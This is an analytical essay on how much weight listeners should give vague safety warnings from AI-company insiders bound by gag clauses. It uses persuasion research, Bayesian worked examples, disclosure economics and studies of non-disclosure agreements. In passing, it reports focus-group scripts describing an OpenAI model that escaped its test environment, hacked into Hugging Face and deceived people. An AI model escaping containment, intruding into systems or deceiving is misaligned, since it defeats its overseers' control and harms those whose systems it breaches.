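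O'Keefe also found that messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than messages that ignored objections (42 studies, about 0.08), while messages that raised an objection and left it unanswered were less persuasive (65 studies, about −0.05). An insider who admits that listeners cannot check the warning raises an objection that a contract may prevent the insider from answering. This could make listeners slightly less likely to agree, but the studies did not involve speakers with an excuse for not answering, and listeners may well make allowances for such an excuse.

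### What remains after a few weeks

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, but the effects of a message's source and its content can change differently over time. Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* reviews studies in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy author. Sometimes these people were more persuaded later than at first, apparently because the arguments still influenced them after the reason for doubt had weakened.

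This happened mainly when both the arguments and the reason for doubt made a strong initial impression. The effect was also stronger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt only afterwards. These conditions are fairly close to what happens when an employee makes a detailed accusation and the company then attacks the employee's motives. Such an accusation might become more persuasive again as people forget the attack.

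A vague warning, by contrast, has an impressive source but few arguments, so once listeners forget who issued it, they have little left to remember. This is an inference from the sleeper effect, not a finding about it, but earlier research cited by Petty and colleagues points the same way. Opinions that people formed by thinking about arguments tended to last longer and predict behaviour better than opinions based on cues such as the speaker's prestige.

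Famous warnings may be an exception. Journalists who quote the line about shiny products nearly always say who wrote it, which reminds readers of the source each time.

### Warnings that leave people guessing

Disaster researchers study warnings by looking at whether people evacuate, take shelter or otherwise protect themselves. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed decades of this work, recommended that a public warning name the hazard, the place, the time, the action to take and the source. They found that people have to understand a warning, believe it and decide that it applies to them before they act, and that they often look for confirmation first. Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry describe the process as a series of questions people ask about whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves and what they could do about it.

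A trusted speaker can help people a lot in judging whether the threat is real, but much less in working out what to do.

The US government unintentionally tested this on a large scale when it introduced colour-coded terror alerts in March 2002. The Homeland Security Advisory System used five colours to show the national level of danger. Before raising the level, officials considered how credible, well corroborated, specific and serious the intelligence was, but the public mainly heard that the level had changed from yellow to orange.

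The Department of Homeland Security withheld details for reasons that resemble an insider's. Sometimes it did not have the details, and sometimes it could not release them. Naming a target publicly could also lead terrorists to choose another.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked officials how they had coped with three orange alerts in 2003 and early 2004. Its report, *Communication Protocols and Risk Communication Principles* (2004), draws on replies from 26 federal agencies and 43 states and territories. For the first alert, in March 2003, 35 of 42 states said they had received general information about threats. Only 8 had received anything about particular sites or events, and 6 anything about timing. By the third alert, that December, 15 had received information about sites or events and 17 about timing.

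When asked about that third alert, 24 of 25 federal agencies said information about timing would have helped them decide what to do, and 34 of 41 states wanted to know which regions or industries were under threat. Across the three alerts, 32 states and 18 agencies said a lack of threat information had made it harder to respond.

Officials reacted to the same colour in very different ways, and they could respond badly even if they believed the warning. One locality took no extra measures because nobody had told it about any possible targets. A federal agency stepped up protection at all of its facilities, whatever their location or risk, and so spread its resources thinly. Another kept its extra measures in place for a week longer than it might have needed to, because it had not heard whether Washington was still on heightened alert.

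GAO's evidence is limited because it comes from officials' reports about themselves, and those officials had a duty to respond that ordinary citizens don't have. More than half of the federal agencies said they always operated at high security, so an orange alert changed little for them, whatever it contained. Nobody issued the same alert with and without details to compare the responses.

The department dropped the colours in 2011. Two years earlier, a task force had told it that people were at best indifferent to the system and at worst had no confidence in it. The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, issues alerts that describe the threat as far as officials can, recommend steps to take and expire on a stated date.

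Insiders at AI companies could adopt part of this without breaking a confidentiality agreement, because a recommendation about what a voter, regulator or job applicant should do is not company information. Leike ended his thread by appealing to OpenAI's staff but didn't suggest anything for others to do. The Right to Warn signatories did better, since they used four principles to tell the companies exactly what to change.

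### Tests of messages about AI risk

No published experiment appears to test warnings from insiders who are bound to silence. The obvious design would be to give one group a warning from a former employee whose contract forbids disclosing the details, give another group the same warning with the details, and perhaps tell a third group nothing about the contract. Existing tests of messages about AI vary other things, such as the kind of harm or the emotional tone.

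The nearest comparison comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with liberal and conservative men and women. Participants turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script changed between the two rounds. The July version argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because three heads of AI companies, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

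For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it. Engagious reports a sizable effect and says that people who had thought the danger was speculative now found it plausible. The account mainly changed what participants believed, although it also horrified many of them.

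This fits the laboratory results, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody randomly assigned participants to the two scripts, and Engagious changed other things too. For example, the August script acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction and dropped an unpopular argument about AI making people dumber. The executives are also poor stand-ins for people like Leike or Daniel Kokotajlo because they were still building the technology they warned about, and a listener could reasonably suspect them of advertising its power. An employee who gave up money to leave might have been more persuasive to both groups.

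*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Some stories were about identifiable victims and others were based on statistics. All the stories increased concern, but those about individuals increased it significantly more, and readers' ratings of how vivid the stories were explained the difference. An insider who has to leave out names and episodes loses this vividness, as well as the details that readers could check. Vivid stories aren't always checkable, since a writer can invent a moving victim.

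Stronger language seems to be an imperfect substitute for detail. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* compares articles written to evoke fear, hope or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, with 9 percent of its readers giving the highest possible rating, against 2 percent of the control group. But readers found that article less credible, which partly offset its effect. An insider who uses alarm in place of facts may therefore lose some of the trust that the warning depends on.

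Getting people to act is even harder, because most insider warnings are about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, which motivates people less than other harms from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, got a similar result in a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that after people had read about various harms from AI, human extinction moved them to act the least, scoring 14 out of 100.

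These trials compared topics, not speakers, so they can't show whether a trusted insider would have raised the score. They do suggest that such a speaker would start from a low base. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund funding proposal for the research, Social Change Lab pointed out that polls consistently found majorities worried about AI and in favour of stronger regulation, yet few people took part in campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest up to that time, in London in February 2026.

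People may support political action on AI without accepting the frightening part of the message. In the first Engagious round, participants backed six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

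## What should a careful listener conclude from a warning that cannot be explained?

How much a vague warning should change a listener's mind depends on how often people would give such a warning when nothing was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The listener multiplies the old odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

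new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Northlake, the imaginary AI company, seriously neglects safety. A researcher then leaves and says, without details, that Northlake does not take safety seriously. The listener estimates that a departing researcher would have a 30 percent chance of saying this if there is neglect and a 10 percent chance if there isn't, since some people leave any company angry. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds of neglect rise from 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8) to 0.75, and the listener should now put the chance of neglect at about 43 percent.

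So the vague warning is evidence of neglect, although neglect is still less likely than not. If the researcher had made an accusation that someone could check, the listener might have thought such an accusation 15 times as likely if there was neglect as if there wasn't. That would have raised the listener's odds of neglect to 3.75 to 1, which is a probability of about 79 percent.

Source credibility matters here mainly because it changes the figure of 0.1, the chance that the researcher would condemn a sound company. An honest expert rarely does that. If the listener thinks this researcher would do so only 2 times in 100, the vague verdict also has a ratio of 15, making it evidence as strong as the checkable accusation. A verdict from someone who condemns every AI company has a ratio close to 1, however expert they are.

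In principle, trust can fully replace specifics in judging whether there is any neglect. But few strangers know a researcher well enough to tell 0.02 from 0.1, and the listener's estimate is 79 percent if the first figure is right and 43 percent if the second is.

### Why false details are risky

Northlake could easily disprove an invented release date, but no record could refute a false claim that it doesn't take safety seriously. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can check which medical school he attended, but they can't easily check whether he is the best, mainly because nobody knows what "best" means. If people make false checkable claims less often than false vague ones, a checkable claim deserves more weight.

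Psychologists have tested part of this reasoning. Liars want to give plenty of detail, because people tend to believe detailed accounts, but they also fear that an investigator will check what they say, so many offer details that nobody can check. In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) had 34 participants steal and copy an exam on a Dutch campus while 38 others went about their normal business. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming innocence, knowing that an interviewer would check it. The innocent participants gave more checkable details, but the difference was less than half as large as in the Israeli experiment that the study repeated.

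The difference was modest, about half a standard deviation, and the meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found the same difference across 28 comparisons. If the number of checkable details follows a bell curve of the same width for liars and truth tellers, a statement one standard deviation above the midpoint between them has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The presence of details alone therefore can't justify a ratio of 15. Most of that weight has to come from someone checking the details, or from the company not refuting them when it has every reason to. A former employee who lies about the company also risks a lawsuit and a career, while the students faced no such risk.

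*Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, reports that when an interviewer asks for details he can check, truthful people add more of them than liars do. A journalist can't rely on this test with a former employee bound by a confidentiality agreement, because the agreement requires even a truthful employee to leave out checkable details, as liars do strategically.

### What a gag does to silence

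Listeners can learn from silence too. Suppose twenty researchers have left Northlake, all free to speak, and none has criticised it. Each had a 0.7 probability of staying silent if there is neglect and 0.9 if there isn't, so each silence multiplies the odds of neglect by about 0.78. One silence changes the odds little, but twenty cut them by a factor of about 150, lowering the listener's belief in neglect from 20 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

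Now suppose all twenty signed a gag clause that suppresses nine in ten criticisms, whether or not they are justified. A leaver then criticises Northlake with probability 0.03 if there is neglect and 0.01 if there isn't, so the probabilities of silence are 0.97 and 0.99. If all twenty stay silent, the odds of neglect fall by only about a third, and the listener should still put the chance of neglect at 14 percent.

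The table gives the listener's final belief in neglect for gags of different strengths, always starting from 20 percent.

| Criticism suppressed | Chance of silence (neglect / no neglect) | All twenty silent | One speaks, nineteen silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| One in five | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Half | 0.85 / 0.95 | 3% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 0.97 / 0.99 | 14% | 34% |

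If twenty former employees are free to speak and only one gives a vague warning, the listener should be reassured, because a negligent company would have produced about six such critics. If all twenty are bound to silence, the same warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the company is negligent from 20 to 34 percent.

A listener who found everyone's silence reassuring and then learned of the gag should move from the top row to the bottom row. If all twenty are silent, the listener's belief rises from almost zero to 14 percent, still below where it started. Learning about the gag only removes the false reassurance. Any further suspicion has to come from the company's reasons for imposing the gag.

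Nobody knows how much criticism OpenAI's agreement suppressed, and nine in ten may be too high. Some evidence comes from ordinary employers. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped companies from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) compared workers' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor before and after these laws, using states that had not changed their rules as a control. Average ratings fell by about 5 percent in an industry with typical use of non-disclosure agreements, and workers became about 20 percent less likely to hide details such as their job title. The published version found that mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

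A rise of 24 percent means that the contracts had been suppressing roughly one in five of the mentions that would otherwise have appeared. In the example, silence would be highly reassuring under a gag that weak. But the share was probably well above one in five for people leaving OpenAI. Glassdoor reviewers can post anonymously, and they weren't risking vested equity worth millions. Many workers had probably never heard of the new laws, and only a little over half of American workers are under such agreements.

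When non-disclosure agreements are loosened, the press seems to report some of what employees could not say before. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened agreements that covered misconduct, news coverage of the affected companies increased and became more negative. The increase was mostly in articles on legal issues and corporate responsibility, and it was concentrated among large, well-known companies.

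Gags also hurt companies that have nothing to hide. If Northlake is sound, its former employees' silence would nearly prove it if they were free to speak, but a gag removes that evidence. Ratings data suggest that this happens to real employers. Sockin and colleagues found that companies' ratings spread further apart after the state laws, though the estimates were noisy. They conclude that broad agreements had let bad employers hide among good ones.

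A regulator who receives few complaints has a similar problem, because little may be wrong or people may be too frightened to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that an outsider can use unverifiable reports to put bounds on how much corruption there is, even if some of the people reporting have reasons to lie. They advise getting people to complain before stepping up enforcement.

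### When twenty silences count as one

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once the truth about Northlake is fixed, one leaver's silence doesn't make another's more or less likely. Real colleagues aren't this independent. All twenty might have worked on products and never seen a safety test. They might share a cautious lawyer, or be waiting for a respected colleague to go first.

If all twenty follow one person's lead, their silences count as one piece of evidence, and the listener's belief falls only from 20 to 16 percent, even with no gag. If they decide in five groups of four, the odds fall by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 150. A listener who can't say how closely the leavers are connected shouldn't put much trust in the factor of 150.

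The same problem leads listeners to overrate agreement among several critics. Three independent critics with a ratio of 3 each would raise the listener's belief to 87 percent. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, the correct figure is 43 percent, the same as for one critic. The listener needs *corroboration*, meaning confirmation by someone with separate access to the facts.

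Investigators sometimes insist on corroboration even when the delay does great harm. Lee and Suen, in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, recall that the first report of child sexual abuse by the American football coach Jerry Sandusky, in 2008, met with disbelief. The authorities told the accuser that they needed more victims before they could bring charges. They arrested Sandusky only after a witness reported another incident in 2010.

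*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who fear retaliation and have personal reasons to speak or keep quiet. In the model, if a court pools several accusations and asks whether the accused did at least one of the things alleged, what the witnesses know can become correlated in a way that makes their reports uninformative. People who hear several complaints about an AI company and conclude that at least one must be true are reasoning much like that court.

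Support from colleagues who stay may be stronger evidence, because they have something to lose. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of Britain's health service, treats visible support as a sign that a report is genuine rather than malicious. But this is one of the model's assumptions, and a popular colleague with a weak case could also attract support.

### What trust cannot tell the listener

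So far the example has treated all neglect as equally serious. Suppose instead that it is mild in 80 percent of cases, such as late safety reports, and severe in 20 percent, such as skipped tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons. Suppose also that a departing employee is equally likely to use the same vague words in either case.

Before the warning, the listener's 20 percent probability of neglect consists of 16 percent for mild neglect and 4 percent for severe neglect. A warning with a ratio of 3 raises these to 34 and 9 percent. If the listener trusts the speaker enough to have no doubt about the neglect, the probabilities rise to 80 and 20 percent. At every level of trust, severe neglect is a quarter as likely as mild neglect.

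In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so a neutral signal changes no one's beliefs. The vague warning is evidence about whether there is neglect, but it is neutral about how bad the neglect is.

This matters because the right response often depends on severity. A regulator who would halt a release only if severe neglect were more likely than not could never act on this warning alone, even if it came from the most trusted researcher in the field. One specific detail might be enough to justify a halt. Suppose Northlake would be ten times as likely to release its Heron model nine days into a six-week test if the neglect were severe as if it were mild. A regulator who already accepts that there is neglect, and then learns of such a release, should put the chance that the neglect is severe at about 71 percent.

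A trusted speaker can help by saying that the neglect is severe, because credibility can support only the distinctions a speaker draws. But "severe" has the same weakness as "best" in Grossman's example. A listener can be certain that Jan Leike meant what he said about safety taking a backseat to shiny products and still not know whether he had in mind rushed paperwork or a dangerous release.

A listener may learn more from what insiders do than from the adjectives they use. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and someone who had seen only mild neglect might not have done so. But if the sceptic quoted by Mowshowitz is right that insiders who expected catastrophe would break their agreements, an insider who stays vague has probably seen something milder. Neither inference is strong, because Kokotajlo wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and people differ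 greatly in how willing they are to break a contract.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have worked out that when a seller knows more than buyers do and can't lie, buyers should assume the worst that his words allow. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later, but he can say nothing or say "at least" some number. If a silent seller's box held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. The same goes for any other number above zero, so the buyer concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to state the true number.

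Milgrom gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman hides is unfavourable, so the salesman may as well reveal everything.

This reasoning works against a departing employee who wants to persuade people. The listener should assume that the person leaving Northlake has no dated document, because they would have mentioned one. A mild complaint would mean that they have nothing worse to report.

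But the argument works only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer knows what the seller is able to reveal. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real listeners can't do. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers might withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. In the better-known theory, investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with none.

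The same logic covers a speaker who has news but isn't allowed to share it, and Grossman's apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and half of all sellers can't label their boxes, either because they don't know the number or because a contract forbids it. An unlabelled box might now be full, but the buyer's best estimate is about 41 apples, because sellers who can label their boxes do so only if they have more than that. If nine in ten sellers can't label their boxes, the estimate rises to about 49, almost the same as the average of 50 for all boxes, so the buyer learns very little from a missing label.

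A listener who knows that a former employee is bound to silence should therefore conclude almost nothing from the missing specifics. The company usually has far more freedom to release its own information. Northlake could publish the dates of the Heron test tomorrow, and it would have a good reason to if they reflected well on it. So the sceptical inference applies better to Northlake than to the person who left, although it is weaker than in the apple case because a company may also keep quiet to protect itself from competitors or hackers.

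Publishing a few reassuring facts doesn't remove the suspicion. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to consider only some of the data, so the salesman shows the most favourable items. The buyer then assumes that the items left out are no better than the worst one shown.

Jung and Kwon (1988) point out in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* that outside news can also expose earlier withholding. If a journalist reported that Northlake had cut the test short, and the company promptly released results that were less bad than people feared, listeners would learn that it had been withholding those results.

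### Unhappy leavers

People who leave a company are not typical of its staff, and many leave because they are unhappy. This weakens a warning only if it makes them more likely to criticise a sound company. If bitterness raises the probability that leavers would criticise a sound Northlake from 0.1 to 0.25, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the warning raises the listener's estimate from 20 percent to only 23 percent. The right comparison is with people who leave other companies, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them issue public warnings.

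The listener also has to consider how the warning reached them. If twenty people leave a sound company and are free to speak, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will criticise it. A negligent company is almost certain to have at least one critic. Someone who hears only that "a former employee has criticised Northlake", without knowing how many others left or what they said, should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that Northlake is negligent only from 20 to 22 percent. If a gag suppresses nine in ten criticisms, the same report is more informative and should raise the estimate to about 39 percent. Social media makes a single criticism harder to judge because people see the angriest thread and not the polite farewells of the other nineteen leavers.

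There is bias in the other direction too. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that job seekers rate negative Glassdoor reviews as more helpful, but that such reviews are relatively scarce. Workers who write them are also more likely to hide their identities, which makes the information less useful. So even if critics are unrepresentative of leavers, those who say only nice things under their own names are too.

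### The gag as an excuse

A person with no evidence can also say "I can't tell you more". If listeners accept this too readily, people can make baseless accusations and blame a gag for the missing evidence.

When a contract stops a critic from giving specifics, a listener shouldn't count the vagueness against the warning, or give the warning extra weight because of what the critic might be hiding. Suppose that 80 percent of critics who are free to speak and have good evidence would give specifics, and that 10 percent of free critics without good evidence would make some up. Then 20 percent of the free critics with good evidence stay vague, compared with 90 percent of those without it, so vagueness should cut the odds that a free critic has good evidence by a factor of 4.5. If a contract prevents both kinds of critic from giving specifics, both stay vague, and their vagueness should leave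 the odds unchanged.

An insider's claim to be bound to silence also has to be true. Without evidence, the listener must take it on trust too, and OpenAI's agreement made the claim harder to check by forbidding signers to disclose its terms. Once the documents leaked, outsiders could at least see what a typical signer had promised.

A genuine gag excuses silence only about what it forbids someone to say. Nobody needs inside information to explain what is wrong with a company's published safety policy, so a critic who is free to do this but doesn't invites the same suspicion as the silent apple seller. When OpenAI released most of its former staff from non-disparagement in May 2024, they lost their contractual excuse for not criticising the company on the basis of public facts, though they still had one for not saying how much computing power the safety team had received.

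## Did the gag clauses themselves persuade people, and of what?

The gag clauses persuaded people mainly that they could not rely on the word of OpenAI's leaders, which is also the conclusion the clauses best support. Some people also concluded that OpenAI had something to hide, or that its technology was dangerous. The clauses are modest evidence that OpenAI was hiding a problem, and almost no evidence about whether its technology was dangerous.

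Sceptics could check the threat to vested equity in the contracts that Vox published on 22 May 2024, which showed the exact wording, the sixty-day deadline and the executives' signatures. They had no similar way to check Leike's remark about shiny products. The contracts therefore supplied the kind of specifics that the warnings lacked, but only about how OpenAI treated people who left, not about its models or how it tested them.

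### Something to hide

A company that demands silence may have no particular secret to protect, though it's natural to suspect one. Most private-sector employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute, and many lawyers presumably include them by habit. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) concedes that no employer wants a disgruntled former employee to attack it unfairly, but calls broad clauses overkill because employers can already sue for defamation.

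The history of OpenAI's clauses also suggests that the company used them out of habit. Jason Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so whoever drafted it can't have been covering up hurried tests of a model released in 2024. The release was also a standard form, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the same silence from people who had never seen a safety test. The company was still using the form in April 2024, when it had far more to lose from criticism, but it could have kept using an old form without anyone deciding to.

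How suspicious a listener should be depends on which term they have learned about. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 60 percent of AI companies that neglect safety use non-disparagement clauses, as do 50 percent of companies that don't neglect it. Finding such a clause at Northlake should raise a listener's belief that the company neglects safety from 20 to only 23 percent. Threatening equity that people have already earned is much rarer. If 6 percent of the negligent companies do it and 2 percent of the others do, finding the threat should raise the listener's belief from 20 to 43 percent.

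The defence that the terms were routine therefore holds for the ban on criticism but not for the threat to employees' equity, which the employment lawyer Vox consulted called unusual. Still, an unusual term isn't necessarily a sign of negligence, and nobody has counted how often negligent and sound companies make such threats. OpenAI's staff held units worth millions that they couldn't easily sell, which gave the company an unusual means of pressure whether or not it neglected safety.

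Anthropic, which presents itself as especially careful about safety, had also used non-disparagement terms, though apparently without tying them to vested equity. If companies with such different reputations used similar terms, the terms give an outsider little evidence about which company is careful.

OpenAI's other defence, that it never enforced the clauses, doesn't help much here, because a company doesn't need to enforce a clause if the threat alone keeps people silent.

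Research on ordinary employers gives the suspicion more support. The Upjohn Institute reports that after three states narrowed non-disclosure agreements, the section of Glassdoor reviews where workers list a company's drawbacks grew by about 8 percent, while the section for its good points stayed the same length. So the agreements had mainly been suppressing complaints. Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ones, which suggests that the agreements had suppressed more at bad employers than at good ones.

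In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited nondisclosure agreements, and that companies filled vacancies faster. Perhaps employers fix more problems when their workers can talk about them. Holstead and colleagues found that news articles were more negative after the state laws and also moved share prices more, so investors seem to have learned something from them.

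These findings don't completely isolate the effect of the contracts. The state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied also strengthened protection against retaliation, which alone could have made workers more candid. The problems that came out were mostly ones like harassment, which any worker can recognise, whereas a former OpenAI employee who thinks the company tests its models badly is making a technical judgment that colleagues may dispute. The research makes it more likely that OpenAI's clauses suppressed real complaints, but it can't show whether those complaints were about safety, pay or an unpleasant manager.

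### How people judge someone who hides things

The Los Angeles Times article *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016) describes seven experiments by Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton on how people judge those who withhold information. In the first, 126 participants chose which of two people they would rather date, based on a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One person had answered "frequently", and the other had ticked "choose not to answer". Sixty-four percent preferred the person who admitted the behaviour.

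In another experiment, participants chose between two job candidates who had been asked for their lowest grade on a final exam at school. One reported an F and the other declined to answer. The participants guessed that the second candidate's grade was better than an F, but 89 percent of them still hired the first, so they held the refusal to answer against the second candidate.

If people judge companies the same way, they could trust OpenAI less because of the clauses without believing that the clauses hid anything terrible.

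John and her colleagues also tested whether it matters why information is missing. Participants rated three possible dates: one who had answered every question, one who had refused to answer two, and one who had apparently answered everything but lost some answers to a computer fault. They were most interested in the first, less interested in the one whose answers were lost, and least interested in the one who refused. Participants were therefore more forgiving when the gap wasn't the person's choice.

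The discovery of the clauses seems to have shifted blame for the missing facts from former employees to OpenAI. Sutskever had said almost nothing about why he left, only that he would work on a personally meaningful project. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* asked why he hadn't said more and pointed to Vox's report on the agreements. This made him look less like the person who refused to answer and more like the one with the computer fault, though outsiders still don't know whether he had signed anything by then. Two weeks later, Platformer suggested the agreements might explain why the charges around the Right to Warn letter felt "so thin".

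John warned that her results apply when someone faces a direct question and others expect an answer. OpenAI was in that position when Vox asked whether Altman's denial contradicted his signature and got no reply. But John's participants judged imaginary dates and job candidates, and people may expect more secrecy from a company.

People also seem bad at predicting how others will react to their hiding something. John's team asked some participants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana and that an employer had asked whether they had ever done drugs. About 70 percent chose not to answer, yet participants playing employers preferred candidates who admitted it. Whoever wrote OpenAI's secrecy terms may have made a similar mistake, considering the criticism the terms would prevent but not how the terms would look if leaked.

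Other experiments suggest that people aren't suspicious enough of missing information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders choose whether to disclose private information and receivers judge what the senders knew. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Receivers should therefore have treated silence as bad news, like the buyer of Grossman's unlabelled box of apples, but many were too trusting unless they received repeated feedback.

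Both results can be true, since John's participants distrusted the candidate who hid a grade but didn't assume the grade was an F. The public also rarely gets the feedback that would teach it to be more suspicious, because when a researcher leaves an AI company quietly, outsiders usually don't learn what the researcher might have said.

A company's good reputation can make its silence look even more innocent. In a laboratory experiment, *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) gave receivers a public signal about what the sender knew. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers assumed the undisclosed information was better. OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit devoted to safe AI were a favourable signal of this kind, and may have led outsiders to interpret its former employees' silence generously until the clauses became public.

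### Whether its leaders' word was good

The clauses are much stronger evidence about candour. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but his signature was on the agreement that contained it. Either he misled the public, or he signed terms that put his employees' savings at risk without finding out what they were, in which case he may be just as badly informed about other things he reassures people about. Both explanations give a listener reason to trust his assurances less.

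The contrast with OpenAI's public image made this worse. Christian, in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, wrote that the agreement contradicted the "open" in the company's name and its talk about transparent development. He acknowledged that how egregious people found it would depend on their industry and their view of employees' rights. But a company that had never promised openness could have used the same contract without looking hypocritical.

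OpenAI's reassurances weren't entirely consistent either. When Senator Grassley wrote to the company in August 2024, a spokesperson replied that it had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In a letter to five other senators that same week, OpenAI promised not to enforce such agreements, with an exception, according to NDTV. The spokesperson may only have been simplifying, but anyone who had followed the story since May had reason to read the company's statements closely.

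The clearest account of someone changing his mind because of the clauses comes from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 he and other former employees tried to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, opposing its plan to become a for-profit. Fortune (2025) quotes Markov's declaration, in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his part in the agreements. According to Futurism's account of his reasoning, Altman told a staff meeting that he hadn't known about the clause, and the leaked documents then contradicted him. Markov concluded that Altman was "very likely lying" to staff about other important topics, including the company's commitment to building AGI safely.

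Markov's last step is the weakest. Someone who lies once deserves less trust in general, but people are especially tempted to lie about things that embarrass them, so a denial during a scandal is weak evidence of how honest they are about other things. Markov was also working for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, but he had been inside OpenAI and may have had other reasons for his view. It is unclear what confidentiality terms still applied to him, so outsiders can't tell whether he gave all the evidence he had.

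According to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, the court refused the brief because it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal issues. The court did not assess whether he was right.

### From a gag to a dangerous technology

The clauses provide almost no direct evidence that OpenAI's technology is dangerous, because companies of all kinds restrict their former staff. Foot Locker, for example, got into trouble with the SEC over its separation agreements, but nobody concluded from them that its shoes were dangerous.

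Psychologists have found a reason why people might make this leap anyway. In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) told students at the University of North Carolina that they would hear a recorded speech. Some expected it to argue that police should never be allowed on campus, a position most students disagreed with, and others expected it to favour mixed dormitories, which most supported. The experimenter then said he couldn't play the tape because a group had objected. For some students the group was the local YM-YWCA, which they liked, and for others it was the John Birch Society, a right-wing organisation they disliked. Half the students were also told that the group had just completed a two-year study of the subject.

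A second experimenter, supposedly running an unrelated survey, then asked the students to mark their opinions on a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree). Students who knew of no ban averaged 16.4 on keeping police off campus. Those who thought the John Birch Society had banned the speech averaged about 11, although they had not heard it. On mixed dormitories, where students already agreed with the speech, the average fell from 7.2 to about 5.

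Censorship backfired in seven of the eight conditions. In the exception, the YM-YWCA had supposedly studied the subject and banned the speech about police. Students in that condition became less interested in hearing the speech, and their opinions stayed about the same.

The researchers' main explanation was *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has threatened. Worchel and Arnold had found the same effect in 1973 with a topic students were neutral about, and it appeared whether or not the students liked the censor. In one version of the experiment, the experimenter said he would ignore the ban and play the tape. This restored the students' freedom to hear it, but those who disliked the censor still moved towards the speech's position, while those who liked the censor moved away from it.

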